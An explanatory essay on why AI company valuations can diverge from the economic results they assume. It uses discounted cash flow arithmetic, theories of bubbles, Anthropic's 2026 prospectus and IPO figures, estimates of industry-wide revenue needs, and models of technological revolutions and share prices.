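# Why AI company valuations can part from the economic results they assume

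## What a share price says about the future

The companies that make artificial intelligence, and those that make the equipment it runs on, are among the most valuable in the world. A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) puts the chip designer Nvidia at about $4.5 trillion in March 2026, Google's owner Alphabet at $3.7 trillion and Microsoft at $3.0 trillion. By mid-August these three, together with Apple, Amazon, Meta and Tesla, were worth a combined $23.7 trillion, according to *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a set of slides by Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University.

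Investors who pay these prices expect AI to do a large share of the work that people now do for pay, and its suppliers to keep much of the gain. One part of this forecast can come true without the other. AI might do the work while competition drives its price down to almost nothing, or one supplier might prosper while most of the others fail. A valuation may therefore not match a company's later profits, or the gains of the wider economy, even if investors were right about the technology.

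Several kinds of company share in the AI boom. Chip makers design the processors (Nvidia, Broadcom) or manufacture them (TSMC in Taiwan). The large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, fill data centres with those chips and use the computing power themselves or rent it out. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic need that power to train and run their models, and software firms like Palantir turn AI into products for businesses and governments. Lenders provide part of the money for data centres and depend on somebody continuing to pay for the computing. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, argue that each kind of company should be judged separately, because the leading chip makers already have large revenues and high margins, while the labs combine fast growth with very uncertain costs.

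### From future cash to today's price

A share entitles its owner to a slice of whatever cash the company pays out, now and later. Money later is worth less than money now, because money now can earn interest. At 4% a year, $100 becomes $104 in a year, so a certain $104 next year is worth $100 today. To value a later payment, an investor divides by 1.04 once for every year of waiting. Shares are risky, so their buyers demand more than a safe 4%, and the yearly return they demand is the discount rate, r. If a share will pay D₁ next year, D₂ the year after and so on, its present value is

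P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The fundamental value of a company is this sum, taken over all the cash that investors can reasonably expect it to pay its owners.

The sum never ends, but it becomes short if the payments grow at a constant rate g for ever. Each term then equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), and a series of that kind adds up to

P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's payment. The growth rate has to stay below the discount rate, since otherwise the terms would not shrink and the sum would have no limit. With D at $5, r at 8% and g at 4%, the share is worth $125. With g at 5% it is worth $167. OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a textbook chapter, gives 10 to 20% as the possible effect of a one-point change in either rate. Here the effect is a third, because the gap between r and g was narrow to start with. High expected growth narrows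 it.

Investors can also run the formula backwards to find the forecast a price implies. In one exercise in the OpenStax chapter, a share sells for $250, pays a $10 dividend this year and has buyers who demand a 12% return. That price makes sense only if the dividend grows by about 7.7% a year forever. If the buyers accepted 10%, the same price would imply growth of only 5.8%. So two people who assume different discount rates can infer different growth forecasts from the same price.

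Many young technology companies pay no dividend, so analysts discount their free cash flow instead. This is the cash left over after running costs and capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips). Analysts forecast it year by year for a limited period, then add one closing figure for all later years. The closing figure usually makes up most of the estimated value. In another OpenStax example, a dividend grows by 13% a year for five years and by 5% a year after that, with a discount rate of 12%. The share is worth $291, of which $220 comes from dividends paid after the fifth year. GMO (2022), an investment firm, admitted that it knew of no company whose growth it could project thirty years ahead "with a straight face".

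Interest rates affect share prices through the discount rate, r. When safe bonds pay more, investors want a higher return from shares too, which reduces the present value of distant cash the most. At a discount rate of 4%, $100 due next year is worth $96.15 today and $100 due in ten years is worth $67.56. At 6%, they are worth $94.34 and $55.84. The higher rate cuts the value of the near payment by 2% and the distant one by 17%, even though the amounts and dates of the payments haven't changed.

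Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in *Rotation from growth to value stocks and its implications* (2022) that shares in companies whose cash lies mostly in the future were almost twice as sensitive to interest rates as shares in established, cash-generating companies. An AI company whose profits lie mainly in the 2030s is in the first group, so its share price can drop sharply when rates rise, even if nothing has happened to AI. But if rates rise because investors expect the economy to grow faster, the company's expected profit growth may rise too, and its share price may hardly move. In *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, Gormsen and Lazarus (2026) found that only changes in "pure discounting", unrelated to growth or risk, pass through to share prices in full.

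### Three links that can break

Three links connect a share price to a country's standard of living: from the price to the company's later profits, from the company's profits to its industry's profits, and from the industry's profits to productivity and living standards.

A company's share price can diverge from its profits, as happened with the cannabis producer Tilray. In October 2018, the month Canada legalised recreational use, investors valued Tilray at more than $13 billion, although its revenue was $28 million and its operating loss was nearly as large. Tilray lost 80.7% of its valuation within about a year, according to Damodaran (2019) in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*. He saw no significant change in the underlying business over that time; investors had given up on the growth they had paid for.

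Online shopping shows how one company's profits can give a misleading picture of its industry. Amazon became enormous, but it lost 90% of its value along the way, and by Damodaran's account more than two-thirds of the dozens of online retailers that were publicly traded in March 2000 failed. An investor who correctly predicted in 1999 that people would shop online, and that one retailer would grow rich from it, could still have lost most of a portfolio spread across the industry.

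The mistake also appears when one adds up the prices. In August 2015 Damodaran calculated the revenue each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its valuation. Facebook needed $129 billion, and the whole group needed $523 billion. His optimistic forecast for the entire online advertising market in 2025 was $466 billion. Any one of those prices might have been defensible, but they could not all be right unless the market outgrew his forecast, so the claim that the group was overpriced depends on that forecast. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) attributes this kind of group overpricing to founders and financiers who are drawn to a big market and each overrate their own chances. Damodaran's 2026 slides apply the same arithmetic to AI companies, including Anthropic, and arrive at required revenues in the trillions of dollars a year.

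The link from industry profits to the wider economy is the hardest to infer from a share price. Economists measure labour productivity as output per hour worked, and over long periods living standards depend heavily on it. Suppose AI cuts the cost of preparing a firm's yearly accounts from $1,000 to $50. If only one supplier has a system that works, it can charge $900 and keep nearly all the gain. If ten suppliers have working systems, the price falls towards $50, the suppliers earn very little, and the gain goes to the firms that need accounts and then to their customers. Output per hour rises equally in both cases. Wang and Chen make the general point that where customers collect the gains, supplier valuations may overstate what shareholders will get.

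The link can also fail in the opposite direction. If the accountants in this example find no other work, the supplier's profit and output per hour both rise while the accountants are worse off. Damodaran makes a similar observation about AI as a whole in his slides, where the scenarios with the largest AI market also have heavy losses of well-paid jobs.

### What economists mean by a bubble

According to *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, economic theorists most commonly define a bubble as a price that differs from the present value of the dividends an asset should pay over its lifetime. In practice, this means a price above that value. In everyday use, a bubble is any price that has gone up fast, but the theorists' definition does not depend on speed. Such a price need not crash and could stay too high for years.

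Brunnermeier (2008) explains in *Bubbles* that the price in a bubble exceeds fundamental value because owners believe they can resell at an even higher price. An investor who buys shares in an AI lab to resell them, despite thinking them overpriced, is therefore helping to sustain a bubble, while one who overestimates the lab's profits and plans to hold the shares for good has made an ordinary forecasting error.

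When investors pay extra for a share because they hope to resell it, that extra amount has to keep growing for them to keep holding the share. Suppose a share's expected dividends are worth $100, but it trades at $120 and investors demand an 8% return. Dividends won't cover the extra $20, so the buyer earns a return on it only if the next buyer pays $21.60 for the same excess a year later. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that the excess vanishes, it has to grow by 35%, to $27, in the years when it survives (1.08 divided by 0.8 is 1.35). Brunnermeier takes this reasoning from the economists Blanchard and Watson.

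Another tradition, which goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger and the economist Hyman Minsky, emphasises the role of credit. A new technology excites investors, lenders finance their purchases, and rising prices encourage more lending until the borrowers cannot pay. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged Bubbles*, studied housing and share markets in 17 countries over 140 years and found that collapses after credit booms tended to bring deeper recessions and slower recoveries. The data-centre lenders matter because this definition of a bubble depends more on who gets hurt than on whether a price is wrong.

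Statisticians look only at the path of the price. Sarkar and Wells regress each day's price on the previous day's. A coefficient of one means the price wanders, and a coefficient above one means it is explosive, with each rise adding to the next. Wang and Chen see a weakness in this method because a young company whose profits are growing explosively will produce the same price curve.

The word "bubble" stays in dispute because calling a price too high requires a model of the right price. *Why Bubbles Occur* describes fundamental value as "difficult, if not downright impossible" to infer in practice. It gives the example of a house, whose value depends on rents 20, 50 or 100 years from now, though nobody knows where people will want to live by then. If an analyst's model values a company at half its market price, the market may be wrong, or the model may have left out a business the company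 has yet to enter. Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, argues that any test of whether a market is efficient also tests the model it relies on.

Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, compares prices with their past trend instead of using company forecasts. His firm, GMO, counts any price more than two standard deviations above its long-run, inflation-adjusted trend as a bubble. This is easy to check, but it assumes that the old trend still applies, which people who expect AI to transform the economy deny.

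Fama defines a bubble more strictly, as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable fall. Past booms give limited help in predicting the fall. *Why Bubbles Occur* cites Greenwood and colleagues, who identified 40 booms in American industries between 1928 and 2012, each with a return above 100% in two years, both outright and relative to the market. In 21 of them, prices then fell by at least 40% within two years. In the other 19, prices kept rising, by 46% on average over the next two years. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025), a survey of definitions, collects statements by economists that most of the profession accepts a single definition, but finds a great variety in use.

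### Four views of AI share prices

There are four competing but overlapping explanations of today's AI valuations, and a person might well accept one for chip makers and another for software firms. The fair-price view is that AI shares are reasonable bets on an uncertain technology, or even too cheap. The speculation view is that a persuasive story and the hope of reselling at a profit keep prices above fundamental value. The lost-gains view is that AI will create great value but competition will pass it to users. The useful-overbuilding view is that investors will lose money on data centres and other infrastructure that society needs.

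## What AI companies must earn to justify their valuations

All four views depend on how much money AI companies will make. Working backwards from a company's price shows how much it would have to make to justify that price. Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, is the easiest company to do this for, because it published its accounts in October 2026 and its shares started trading a month later.

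### Anthropic's accounts

A company must file a prospectus describing its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, gave outsiders their first detailed view of the company's accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Its operating costs were slightly higher, leaving an operating loss of $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. Its net loss, which also includes financing and changes in the value of the company's debts, was $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, ranks this among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded.

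Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, cost Anthropic no cash. It comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. If someone lends a company $100 and can swap the loan for shares worth $100 at the time, the note is worth $900 once those shares are worth $900. The company then has to book an $800 loss although it has paid nobody anything, and the loss grows as the company does better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes have in effect already become shares. The charge therefore matters to a valuation only because the noteholders now own part of the company.

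*The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) gives Anthropic an operating loss of over $8 billion for the half-year, but that figure is the $8.3 billion left after subtracting the accounting charge from the net loss. About $7.6 billion of it arose outside the company's operations. Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue by only $693 million.

Anthropic also published an adjusted profit, which excludes the cost of shares given to employees and non-cash donations to charity. By this measure it made $1.6 billion in the half-year, a margin of about 10%. The margin rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. Many technology companies report profits this way. It makes their results look better than they are, because paying staff in shares reduces existing owners' stake in the company.

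A week later Anthropic added its results for July to September. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, but an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company put this down mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

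Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 47% in the third. Damodaran blames a shortage of computing power, gains by OpenAI, and customers who switched to cheaper open-source models. By the end of October, however, annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) had reached about $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month before, according to *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

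### What investors paid

Anthropic first asked for $70 to $78 a share, then sold at $83 on 18 November. The next morning the shares opened at $111.50 and eased to about $107 by midday, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81 billion. It raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price to investors such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the two sales together made the largest flotation on record.

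Anthropic's valuation at each of these prices depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) estimates that about 13.1 billion shares would exist after the flotation, and that options and restricted shares held by employees and others could bring the total to 15.9 billion. Reuters calculated a valuation of $1.4 trillion at $78 a share. That implies about 17.9 billion shares, so it presumably includes further shares that Anthropic expects to issue.

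| Share price | 13.1 billion shares | 15.9 billion shares | 17.9 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (selling price) | $1.09 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97 (first-day close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.74 trillion |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.46 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $2.00 trillion |

The wider share counts suit a backward valuation better, since anyone who buys a share today will split future profits with everyone who owns shares by then. They overstate the valuation slightly, because option holders must pay to turn their options into shares. At the selling price, the widest count gives a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion.

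### From the price to the revenue

Someone who pays V for a company and wants a yearly return of r needs the company to be worth V(1 + r)^T after T years, if it pays no dividends in the meantime. Suppose that investors will then pay M times a year's profit for it. Its yearly profit must by that time have reached V(1 + r)^T / M. Profit is revenue multiplied by the profit margin m, so

required revenue = V(1 + r)^T / (M × m)

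To return 10% a year over five years, a company valued at $1.5 trillion must be worth $2.42 trillion in late 2031. If investors then pay 25 times profit, it has to earn about $97 billion a year, which requires about $387 billion in revenue at a 25% profit margin.

This is roughly eight times second-quarter revenue at an annual rate, 5.7 times the third-quarter rate, and less than five times the October figure. From the third-quarter rate, revenue would have to grow by about 42% a year for five years. A company that has just grown by 47% in three months might find that easy for a year or two, but sustaining it would mean adding more dollars of revenue each year. Some of today's revenue is also insecure, because five customers supply about a quarter of it and many customers pay by usage without a long contract.

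The 25% margin is harder to reach than it looks. Damodaran finds that computing costs fell from more than 250% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue to 48%. If they stay at 48%, salaries, selling costs, taxes and all other expenses can take no more than 27% of revenue.

The multiple of 25 also assumes future growth. If a company pays out all its profit, the formula P = D/(r − g) makes its price 1/(r − g) times next year's profit. With a required return, r, of 10%, a multiple of 25 means that investors in 2031 would still have to expect profits to grow at a rate, g, of 6% a year forever. A multiple of 15 needs growth of about 3.3%.

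| Assumption changed | Yearly profit needed | Yearly revenue needed | Times third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case above) | $97 billion | $387 billion | 5.7 |
| Investors want 15% a year, not 10% | $121 billion | $483 billion | 7.1 |
| Price is 15 times profit, not 25 | $161 billion | $644 billion | 9.5 |
| Price is 35 times profit | $69 billion | $276 billion | 4.1 |
| Margin is 15%, not 25% | $97 billion | $644 billion | 9.5 |
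| Margin is 35% | $97 billion | $276 billion | 4.1 |
| Buyers wait ten years, not five | $156 billion | $622 billion | 9.2 |
| Valuation is $1.74 trillion | $112 billion | $448 billion | 6.6 |
| Number of shares grows 5% a year | $123 billion | $493 billion | 7.3 |

Margin and multiple affect the required revenue most, and they tend to move together, because strong competition would lower the margin and also make investors less willing to pay a high multiple. With a margin of 15%, a multiple of 15 and a required return of 15%, revenue has to reach $1.3 trillion. With a margin of 35%, a multiple of 30 and a required return of 8%, $210 billion is enough. Allowing more time raises the revenue target but lowers the annual growth needed to reach it. Reaching $622 billion in ten years takes growth of about 25% a year.

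The required revenue also changes with the share price. Between the first trade on 19 November and that day's close, the revenue needed in 2031 fell from about $515 billion to $448 billion. The difference of about $67 billion is roughly a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

The formula applies to the whole company, but an investor owns a fixed number of shares, so issuing new shares raises the value the company must reach. If the number of shares grows by 5% a year, it is 28% higher after five years, and the company must be worth 28% more for each share to have earned the same 10%. The last row of the table includes this increase, which is too large if Anthropic sells the new shares for cash at a fair price, because the company can earn a return on the cash. Shares given to staff bring in no cash and are a cost. A valuer can subtract that cost from the margin or add the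 shares to the share count, but shouldn't do both.

The formula also assumes that profits go to the shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a special share. An investor who suspects that the company will one day give up profit for safety should require a higher r.

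### Other people's arithmetic

Damodaran's full valuation of Anthropic is $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the selling price. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists his assumptions. Revenue approaches $1 trillion in 2036, the operating margin is 27.5%, the discount rate is 9.74%, and every $3 of extra revenue requires $1 of new capital. Growing at 9.74% a year, $1.48 trillion becomes $3.75 trillion after ten years. An operating profit of $275 billion would leave about $206 billion after tax at 25%, so his figures imply a price of around 18 times profit in 2036. That multiple is cautious, but it depends on a very bold revenue forecast. His forecasts for 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. With his other assumptions unchanged, the worst case would make Anthropic worth about $300 billion.

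Ten days before the prospectus came out, the investment research firm New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and that it might be worth as little as $144 billion (Dina, 2026, *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*). The prospectus makes the lower figure hard to defend. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a $144 billion valuation would put the rest of the business at less than one quarter's revenue. Such a low value is plausible only if one expects Anthropic's computing commitments of about $895 billion to become a heavy burden.

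*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates the return to a buyer of Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that revenue after next year grows at Alphabet's best ten-year pace. If revenue next year is $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. If it is $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9%. The lower revenue figure already looks out of date, because annualised revenue was $81 billion in October and growth would have to stop almost at once for next year's total to be only $82 billion. Even so, a single year's revenue can determine whether $2 trillion is a good or a bad price.

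The finance professor Ludovic Phalippou thinks exercises like these prove little. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product is so new, and that the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics. He suggests that the gap between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes from assuming 3.5% instead of 3% growth in the distant future. That is an exaggeration, because at a discount rate near 10%, the extra half-point raises the value of the distant years by about 8%. The large differences come from revenue and margins, which people can debate with evidence. He is right that the mathematics can't settle what Anthropic is worth, but a backward calculation has the narrower purpose of showing what buyers at a given price must believe.

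### From revenue to wages

If AI companies earn most of their money by doing work that people are now paid to do, they can only reach their revenue targets by replacing a much larger amount of wages. Suppose an employer saves $100 in wages by using Anthropic's models and pays Anthropic $20 of it. The employer has to cover the costs of switching and of checking the output from the remaining $80. At that rate, for Anthropic to earn $387 billion a year, its customers would have to cut about $1.9 trillion a year in wages.

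American employers pay about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries. People worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion from their work, about half of world output. So Anthropic alone would have to replace the equivalent of 15% of American wages, or 3% of the world's. On Damodaran's forecast of $1 trillion, the figure would be $5 trillion of wages.

The one-fifth share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. To support the same share price, AI would have to replace $770 billion of wages if Anthropic could keep half of the savings, but $3.9 trillion if competition cut its share to a tenth.

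Some of the revenue could come from spending other than wages. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software, a figure the analyst Ben Bajarin cited in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). About a quarter of that would cover Anthropic's whole $387 billion, but software firms would lose the revenue, and their share prices depend on keeping those customers. Firms may also pay for work that nobody did before, such as testing a program more thoroughly or reading every contract instead of a sample, and consumers pay for their own subscriptions.

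Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. If they and all its other customers spent 5.7 times as much, Anthropic would reach the target, and these large customers would still spend less than 0.6% of their expenses on it. This is compatible with the $1.9 trillion of wages, which is what customers must save, not what they pay, for the purchase to be worth making if savings on wages are its only benefit.

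Large firms spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 per employee on software each year, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. To collect $387 billion on top of existing budgets, Anthropic would need firms to spend another $3,500 on each of 110 million employees. That is possible, but few firms will spend that much on a tool that makes their staff slightly faster.

### What the whole industry must earn

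Anthropic's target follows from its share price. The industry as a whole also has a target that doesn't depend on share prices, because somebody has to recover the money spent on chips and data centres.

The venture investor David Cahn has published a rough version of this calculation every year since 2023. In *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026), he takes Nvidia's expected annualised data-centre revenue and doubles it, because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre. He doubles it again to leave a 50% margin for the cloud company and the AI company together. The result is $1.5 trillion, up from $200 billion in his first estimate. As a check, he doubles the roughly $750 billion that the large cloud companies are expected to spend on data centres in 2026 and gets the same answer.

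Customers must pay the $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment the companies buy in one year. If chips last five years, that is $300 billion a year. But the companies buy more equipment every year. After five years of spending at this rate, five years' worth of equipment is in use at once, and customers must pay $1.5 trillion every year.

The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings use a fuller model and get a similar figure in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026). They estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. Over the next six years, the firms would need to earn $2.4 trillion to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. With the spending that analysts forecast up to 2030 included, the firms would need to earn $13.1 trillion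 to $18.7 trillion over ten years, an average of $1.3 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year. Bernstein and Cummings conclude that AI is in a financial bubble.

Their result depends on how long the equipment keeps generating revenue. They assume it lasts five to six years, as technology firms generally expect of their chips, and is then worth nothing, but buildings and power connections last much longer. The estimate may also miss some of the gains. For example, Meta uses a good deal of its computing power to choose which advertisements people see, and any benefit shows up as advertising revenue. However, part of the $277 billion comes from labs in which the cloud companies own stakes, and the two economists note that leaving it out would make the requirement even harder to meet.

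In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management published a much lower figure, calculating that a 10% return on current AI investments could require $650 billion of revenue a year, equal to $35 a month from every iPhone user. The consulting firm Bain had earlier estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 to support more than $500 billion of yearly data-centre investment, and expected it to fall $800 billion short, as Tom's Hardware reported. Bain's estimate works out to about $4 of yearly revenue for each dollar of yearly investment, compared with $2 over the equipment's life under Cahn's rule.

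Expected spending already exceeds the assumptions behind both estimates. J.P. Morgan expected the large cloud companies to spend $533 billion in 2026, but Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion for that year and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Under Cahn's rule, the 2027 spending would have to generate $2.2 trillion in lifetime revenue.

These totals include only what final customers pay, because adding up the revenues of Anthropic, its cloud suppliers and Nvidia would count the same dollar three times. On this basis, the $387 billion that Anthropic needs is about a quarter of a $1.5 trillion industry. If all of that $1.5 trillion came from savings on wages, and sellers again kept a fifth of the savings, AI would have to replace $7.5 trillion of paid work a year. That is more than half of what American employers now pay, or about an eighth of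 what employers pay worldwide.

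## The case that AI shares are fairly priced or too cheap

An investor can reasonably buy Anthropic at $1.5 trillion without believing that its revenue will reach $387 billion, as long as the good outcomes, weighted by their probability, make up for the bad ones. People who think AI shares are fairly priced start from this point and add that uncertainty about a company's future can itself make its shares worth more.

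### Why doubt can raise a fair price

Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value even when the average expected growth rate stays the same. Suppose a share will pay a dividend (D) of $1 next year, and buyers want a return (r) of 10% a year. If everyone knows that the dividend will grow (g) by 5% a year forever, the formula P = D/(r − g) gives a price (P) of $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth $12.50 in the first case and $50 in the second, or $31.25 on average. The average is above $20 because faster growth adds $30 to the value, while slower growth subtracts only $7.50.

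An analyst who uses the formula to work backwards from a price of $31.25 will infer growth of 6.8% and may accuse the buyers of wishful thinking, although the buyers' average forecast is 5%. Once the actual growth rate is known, the price rises or falls by 60%, but $31.25 was a fair price in either case.

| Yearly dividend growth | How long it lasts | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | Forever | $20.00 |
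| 4% or 6% | Forever | $20.83 |
| 2% or 8% | Forever | $31.25 |
| 1% or 9% | Forever | $55.56 |
| 2% or 8% | 20 years, then 5% | $21.69 |
| −10% or 20% | 20 years, then 5% | $83.11 |

Much of the effect comes from assuming that the growth rates last forever. No company can outgrow the economy forever, and if the gap between 2% and 8% growth lasts only 20 years, uncertainty about which rate will occur raises the price by just 8%. But a young AI company has a much wider range of possible futures. In the last row, the dividend either shrinks by 10% a year or grows by 20%, and the fair price is four times what it would be if growth were certain to be 5%. A buyer at that price has a 50% chance of losing 94% of the investment.

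The table also shows how easily an analyst could defend very different prices, since widening the range by one point at each end raises it from $31 to $56.

In *Was There A Nasdaq Bubble In The Late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) applied this reasoning to the American exchange where most internet companies traded. They used a valuation model to estimate how much uncertainty about future profitability would justify the prices at the peak. The amount was high but plausible, and it might also explain why the shares swung so much. The peak prices could therefore have been rational, but the result doesn't prove that they were, because nobody can observe investors' uncertainty directly.

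They also found that doubt adds most to share prices when the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, is low. In the example above, cutting the required return from 10% to 9% raises the price from $20 to $25 under certainty, but from $31 to $57 under doubt. Shares in companies with very uncertain futures are therefore the most exposed to a fall when investors become more cautious.

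### How shares can fall because a technology succeeds

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) uses a model in which all investors are rational to explain why the shares of innovative companies often soar and then collapse, even when the innovation goes on to change the economy.

In the model, a new technology arrives and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower productivity. A few small firms, the "new economy", start using it, while other firms keep their old methods and watch the results. After some years everyone decides whether to switch. Switching is irreversible and uses up 10% of the economy's capital, so they switch only if the expected gain is large enough to make up for the lost capital and the remaining risk.

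At first, the technology's failure would hurt only the few firms that use it. Investors who own many different shares would hardly notice, so they demand no extra return for that risk, and doubt raises the price as in the table. As the switch becomes more likely, the same doubt extends to everyone's income. If most of the economy is about to depend on the technology, a disappointment would make people poorer just as the new economy's shares fell. Investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return for bearing it, and the higher discount rate lowers the price.

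Good news about the technology thus raises both the cash that investors expect and the rate at which they discount it. Early on, the first effect is larger, so prices rise. Near the switch, the second effect becomes larger, and prices fall.

The mathematics shows how abrupt the change can be. When there is no chance of a switch, doubt multiplies the new economy's price by

exp(½A²σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the unknown productivity gain and A is a number that grows with the time remaining. If the economy has just switched, the multiplier becomes

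exp(½A²(1 − 2γ)σ²)

where γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. The model sets γ at 4, so the ½ in front turns into −3½. With the paper's other values, A is about 18 and σ about 3.5 percentage points. If the decision is on a knife edge, a new-economy firm is then worth about a fifth as much after a narrow yes as after a narrow no, with almost the same expected cash.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated this economy 50,000 times. In about 2% of the runs, the technology was adopted throughout the economy, and the new economy's price typically rose to a peak and then fell for about five years. In 5% of those runs, the fall took less than 1.7 years. Yet investors never expected a fall, and across all 50,000 runs they earned on average exactly the return they demanded. This rise and fall appears only because historians pick out the few technologies that succeeded. It was weaker, but still present,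 in a version where workers eventually receive all the productivity gains.

If the model applies to AI, shares in AI companies could drop sharply in the same years that other firms begin to use the technology well. The drop would not mean earlier buyers had been foolish.

### The evidence from railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on two episodes. Its most distinctive prediction is that the new economy's beta will climb steeply before the switch and peak when it happens. Beta measures how far a share tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%.

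For the internet, they compared the Nasdaq index with shares on the older New York exchanges. Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Its volatility, the typical size of its yearly swings, rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002, while volatility on the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21%. Both groups of shares hit their low in October 2002, which the two economists take as the time of the switch. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital cannot explain, then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004.

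The evidence for American railways comes from share prices between 1830 and 1861. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. From June 1853 to October 1857, railway shares lost 58% and other shares lost 34%. That period ended soon after the first railway bridge crossed the Mississippi.

These results fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The date of the switch comes largely from the share prices that the model is supposed to explain. Productivity is a more independent check, but its timing fits the model poorly. Pástor and Veronesi themselves quote Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, as saying that growth in output per hour had already picked up between 1995 and 2000, well before 2002. The railway data are sparse, with never more than five usable shares in any month before 1848, and a banking panic in 1857 could also explain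 falling prices.

The model also leaves out large-scale investment. Its new economy stays tiny until the switch, while the large cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year before anyone knows how much AI will raise productivity. Pástor and Veronesi concede that telecoms companies overinvested in the 1990s and that irrationality may have contributed. They argue only that irrationality can't be the whole explanation, because theories of investor psychology seldom predict a rise in beta.

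### Why nobody can prove that a price is wrong

The earlier $125 share will pay $5 next year and 4% more each year after that. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the company can still value the share differently. One who thinks buyers should demand a 10% annual return for the risk values it at $83 and calls it overpriced. One who thinks 8% is enough finds the price exactly right.

Eugene Fama's joint hypothesis problem is that any test of market efficiency also tests the analyst's model of returns, so if the test fails, nobody knows whether the market or the model was wrong. In an interview with Hartley (2025), *Efficient Markets Hypothesis and Modern Finance*, Fama called this an "unsolvable dilemma". Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates the problem with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on its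 beta. Researchers have found that actual returns don't follow that rule, but this could mean either that investors misprice shares or that they care about risks that beta leaves out.

Waiting for later returns doesn't help much. If a share's yearly return swings by around 40%, as Nasdaq's did in 2002, it would take about 1,600 years of data to tell an average return of 8% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence.

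Fama answers the economist Robert Shiller in the same way. Shiller showed that share prices move far more than they should if investors always demanded the same return. Fama accepts this and concludes that the return they demand changes over time. He says that anyone who calls the changes irrational has to show it. Cochrane (2013), a finance economist and ally of Fama's, goes further and treats excessive price swings and varying expected returns as mathematically the same finding.

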